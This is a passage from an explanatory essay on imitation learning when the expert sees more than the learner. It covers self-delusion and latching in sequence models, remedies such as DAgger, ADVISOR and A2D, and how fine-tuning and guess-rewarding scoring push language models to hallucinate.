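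*Informed POMDP* (2023) treats it as established that imitating an expert with full information gives suboptimal policies for learners without it. Such imitation has still succeeded in driving and legged locomotion, as Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues note in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022). The gap between expert and learner is small if the learner's observations reveal nearly everything the expert used. It matters most when the learner could easily gather information that would prevent a serious mistake.

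### When a learner treats its own guess as evidence

Sometimes a learner can get the missing information without deliberately looking for it, because each action has a visible result. A learner with memory could then start with a guess and correct it. But if it learned only from recordings, it may draw the wrong conclusion from its own actions.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this self-delusion. In the recordings, the expert's action is evidence about the situation. If the expert opens the left door, the prize is on the left. A sequence model, which predicts the next item from everything before it, learns this correctly. But when the model picks the left door at random, it applies the same rule to its own action and predicts with certainty that the prize is there.

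Ortega and colleagues demonstrate the effect with five slot-machine arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the learner pulls arm 3 first and gets nothing:

- The pull itself looks like the expert's choice, so it multiplies the odds of arm 3 against any other arm by 0.6/0.1 = 6.
- The missing payout multiplies those odds by 0.25/0.75 = 1/3.
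- Together they double the odds, so the learner's belief that arm 3 is best rises from 20% to 33%, although the only real evidence was bad.

A learner that ignored its own choice and used only the result would lower its belief to about 8%. In three runs of 20 pulls, the model that treated its own actions as evidence settled on a wrong arm twice, while the model that used only the results ended up mostly pulling the best arm in all three. Three runs are too few to test this, but the arithmetic explains their outcome.

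Swamy and colleagues studied a similar problem over 2,000 steps and found that small changes in the settings could decide whether a learner trained on recordings recovered. A simplified calculation suggests why. Suppose the expert picks the best of five arms 60% of the time, as before, but each pull now returns an imperfect signal indicating whether the arm was right. If the learner keeps pulling one wrong arm, its own choices raise its belief that the arm is right by a fixed amount per step, while the signals lower that belief by an amount that depends on how reliable they are. If the signals are wrong 10% of the time, the belief rises on average and the learner stays with the arm for good, but if they are wrong 9% of the time, the belief falls on average and the learner eventually switches.

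Engineers have seen this behaviour, known as latching, in real driving policies, which keep repeating their last steering, braking or acceleration command. Adding a memory can therefore make a policy worse. In Swamy and colleagues' tests on continuous control tasks, learners trained only on recordings did worse when they had access to the history. The position of the robot arm in Malili's experiments misleads a policy in a similar way, because it is good evidence only while a person is steering. Monitors that rely on the policy's uncertainty probably also miss latching, since the policy becomes more certain each time it repeats the mistake.

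DAgger can fix latching, but not the missing look. When the expert labels the learner's own runs, the training data include cases where the learner pulled a wrong arm and the expert recommended another, so the learner learns that its earlier actions carry no information. Swamy and colleagues prove that this training lets the learner match the expert's average reward in the long run if the history eventually reveals the hidden information and early mistakes are recoverable. But in the two-door example, the first mistake already brings a penalty of 10.

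Ortega and colleagues reach a similar remedy from the theory of causation. In their method, counterfactual teaching, the learner acts and the expert then reveals what it would have done, so an expert must be available during training. In 2021 they described learning the same thing from recordings alone as an open problem, and argued that no amount of data solves it without assumptions about what the expert knew. A more general theory in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) covers hidden information that changes during a run and bounds the resulting imitation gap.

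### Remedies and what each one needs

The most direct remedy is to give the expert no more information than the learner has. A person who steers a robot while seeing only through its cameras also has to look behind the door, so the demonstrations will include that step. In a two-dimensional version of the corridor task, Weihs and colleagues found that students learned better from teachers whose view was closer to their own. But the expert must be able to do the task with the limited view, and demonstrations will probably take longer. Sharing the cameras may also not be enough, because a person can recognise a shadow that the detector labels as a pedestrian. To demonstrate caution towards doubtful detections, the person would have to drive using only the detector's output.

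Other remedies keep the well-informed expert but add a reward. ADVISOR, by Weihs and colleagues, trains an auxiliary network to predict the expert's action from the learner's observations. The learner imitates the expert where the prediction is good and relies more on trial and error where it is poor. At the two doors, the network can't predict which door the expert will open, so the learner tries different actions and can discover that looking first helps. After a look, the expert's choice is predictable, and the learner goes back to imitating. Weihs and colleagues report that ADVISOR did better than pure imitation, pure reinforcement learning and fixed combinations of the two on a suite of simulated tasks. It needs a reward and a place where the learner can safely make mistakes.

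Warrington and colleagues change the expert instead. Their method, A2D, repeats three steps:

1. Let the learner act, at first with some help from the expert.
2. Adjust the expert so that a learner imitating it would earn more reward.
3. Train the learner to imitate the adjusted expert.

In the driving example, this gives the expert a reason to slow down for the truck even when it knows no child is there, because a learner that copies it will then be safe. A2D earned more reward than ordinary imitation in this test and avoided collisions. It also found the best policy in Tiger Door and Frozen Lake. But the expert has to be a trainable network, which rules out a human. The method also needs a reward and access to the full state, normally in a simulator.

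Another approach no longer trains the learner to copy the expert's actions, and uses the extra information only to judge the learner's own. *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) does this for robots that have to act in order to see better. During training, the component that estimates how good an action was can use the true state or additional sensors, while the policy that chooses the action receives only the inputs the robot will have when deployed. The extra sensors make this possible outside a simulator, but the method still needs a reward.

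All three methods therefore need someone to specify a penalty of 10 for the wrong door and 0.5 for a look. Engineers often choose imitation because such numbers are hard to write down for a real task. The problem may have persisted mainly because the known remedies for a badly matched expert mostly give up the convenience that made imitation attractive. An engineer can write a rule by hand, such as slowing down for every detection with a confidence between 0.1 and 0.9, but then the caution comes from the engineer rather than the demonstrations.

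### Other obstacles

Planning under uncertainty has long been studied without relying on demonstrations. A planner of this kind keeps a belief, which is a probability for every possible state of the world, and computes how each action would change it. It would immediately find the option of looking at the two doors. But 20 doubtful detections allow about a million combinations of real and false objects, and a planner that looks ten steps ahead, with five actions and two possible observations at each step, has up to ten billion sequences to consider. Bühler and colleagues say that such planners run in real time only after major simplifications, which often leave out the typical errors of perception. This well-documented computational burden explains why engineers don't simply replace the learned policy with a planner, but it doesn't explain why learned policies lack caution.

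Confidence values are also least reliable in the situations where they matter most. Bühler and colleagues exclude anomalies for this reason, and calibration fails more generally when conditions change. In the two-door example, a learner that is 99% confident but right only 80% of the time opens a door immediately, with an expected payoff of −1.2. Bühler and colleagues suggest finding consistent errors on validation data and correcting them separately, but this works only for errors that appear in that data. Large pre-trained models make this harder. Sinha and colleagues point out that engineers can rarely inspect such a model's training data, and that it is unclear what counts as unfamiliar to a model trained on the internet.

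Many current policies also have no obvious place to enter a confidence value. Soft BEV relies on a separate detector, whereas VLAs, as Sinha and colleagues describe, replace hand-specified boundaries between modules with representations that emerge from training. This may have slowed work on uncertain inputs, but that is an inference and not a very strong one, since engineers can add an input for the noise level or have the encoder output a variance. They would still need to determine how the policy should use that value.

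The usual tests give researchers little reason to work on the problem. Swamy and colleagues note that standard benchmarks such as the PyBullet suite, a set of simulated control tasks, are fully observed, so behaviour cloning can match the expert there. They had to hide information to study the difficulty, much as Bühler and colleagues had to add ghosts. Datasets are limited in a related way. According to Sinha and colleagues, most groups collect and release only successful expert demonstrations. These reports at least partly document that benchmarks are clean, but nobody has measured whether that is why so few methods exist. It seems likely, because a policy that accepts a penalty of 0.5 to look will score worse on a benchmark where there is nothing to find out.

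### Language models trained on other people's knowledge

Language models have a similar problem when developers fine-tune them on answers written by people. Suppose a question asks where a little-known chemist was born, and the writer knows the town or looks it up. If the model did not learn this fact in pre-training, the example teaches it to name a specific town in reply to a question it can't answer. The writer is like the expert who knows the right door, and the answer contains neither "I don't know" nor the search. Replacing such answers with "I don't know" would help, but developers would first have to find out which facts the model lacks. Ortega and colleagues describe the general case, in which people write text using information that the model can't see. They add that a model can then treat its own earlier sentences as evidence, so that one invented fact supports the next.

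Scoring can make this worse. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing is better than abstaining. If a wrong answer loses a point, the same guess averages −0.8, and abstaining is better. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests of language models use the first kind of scoring and so reward guessing. As with the robots, the remedy is to state the penalty for a mistake.

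A model could still abstain sensibly if it could reliably estimate its own chance of being right. Recent evidence on agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as web search, is discouraging. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the current step number alone. Averages over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a run. These tests measured confidence rather than decisions to abstain, but an agent that abstained based on such confidence would often do so at the wrong moments. Lin and colleagues also note that part of the uncertainty comes from unreliable tools and changing environments, and that this part cannot be estimated by examining the model itself.
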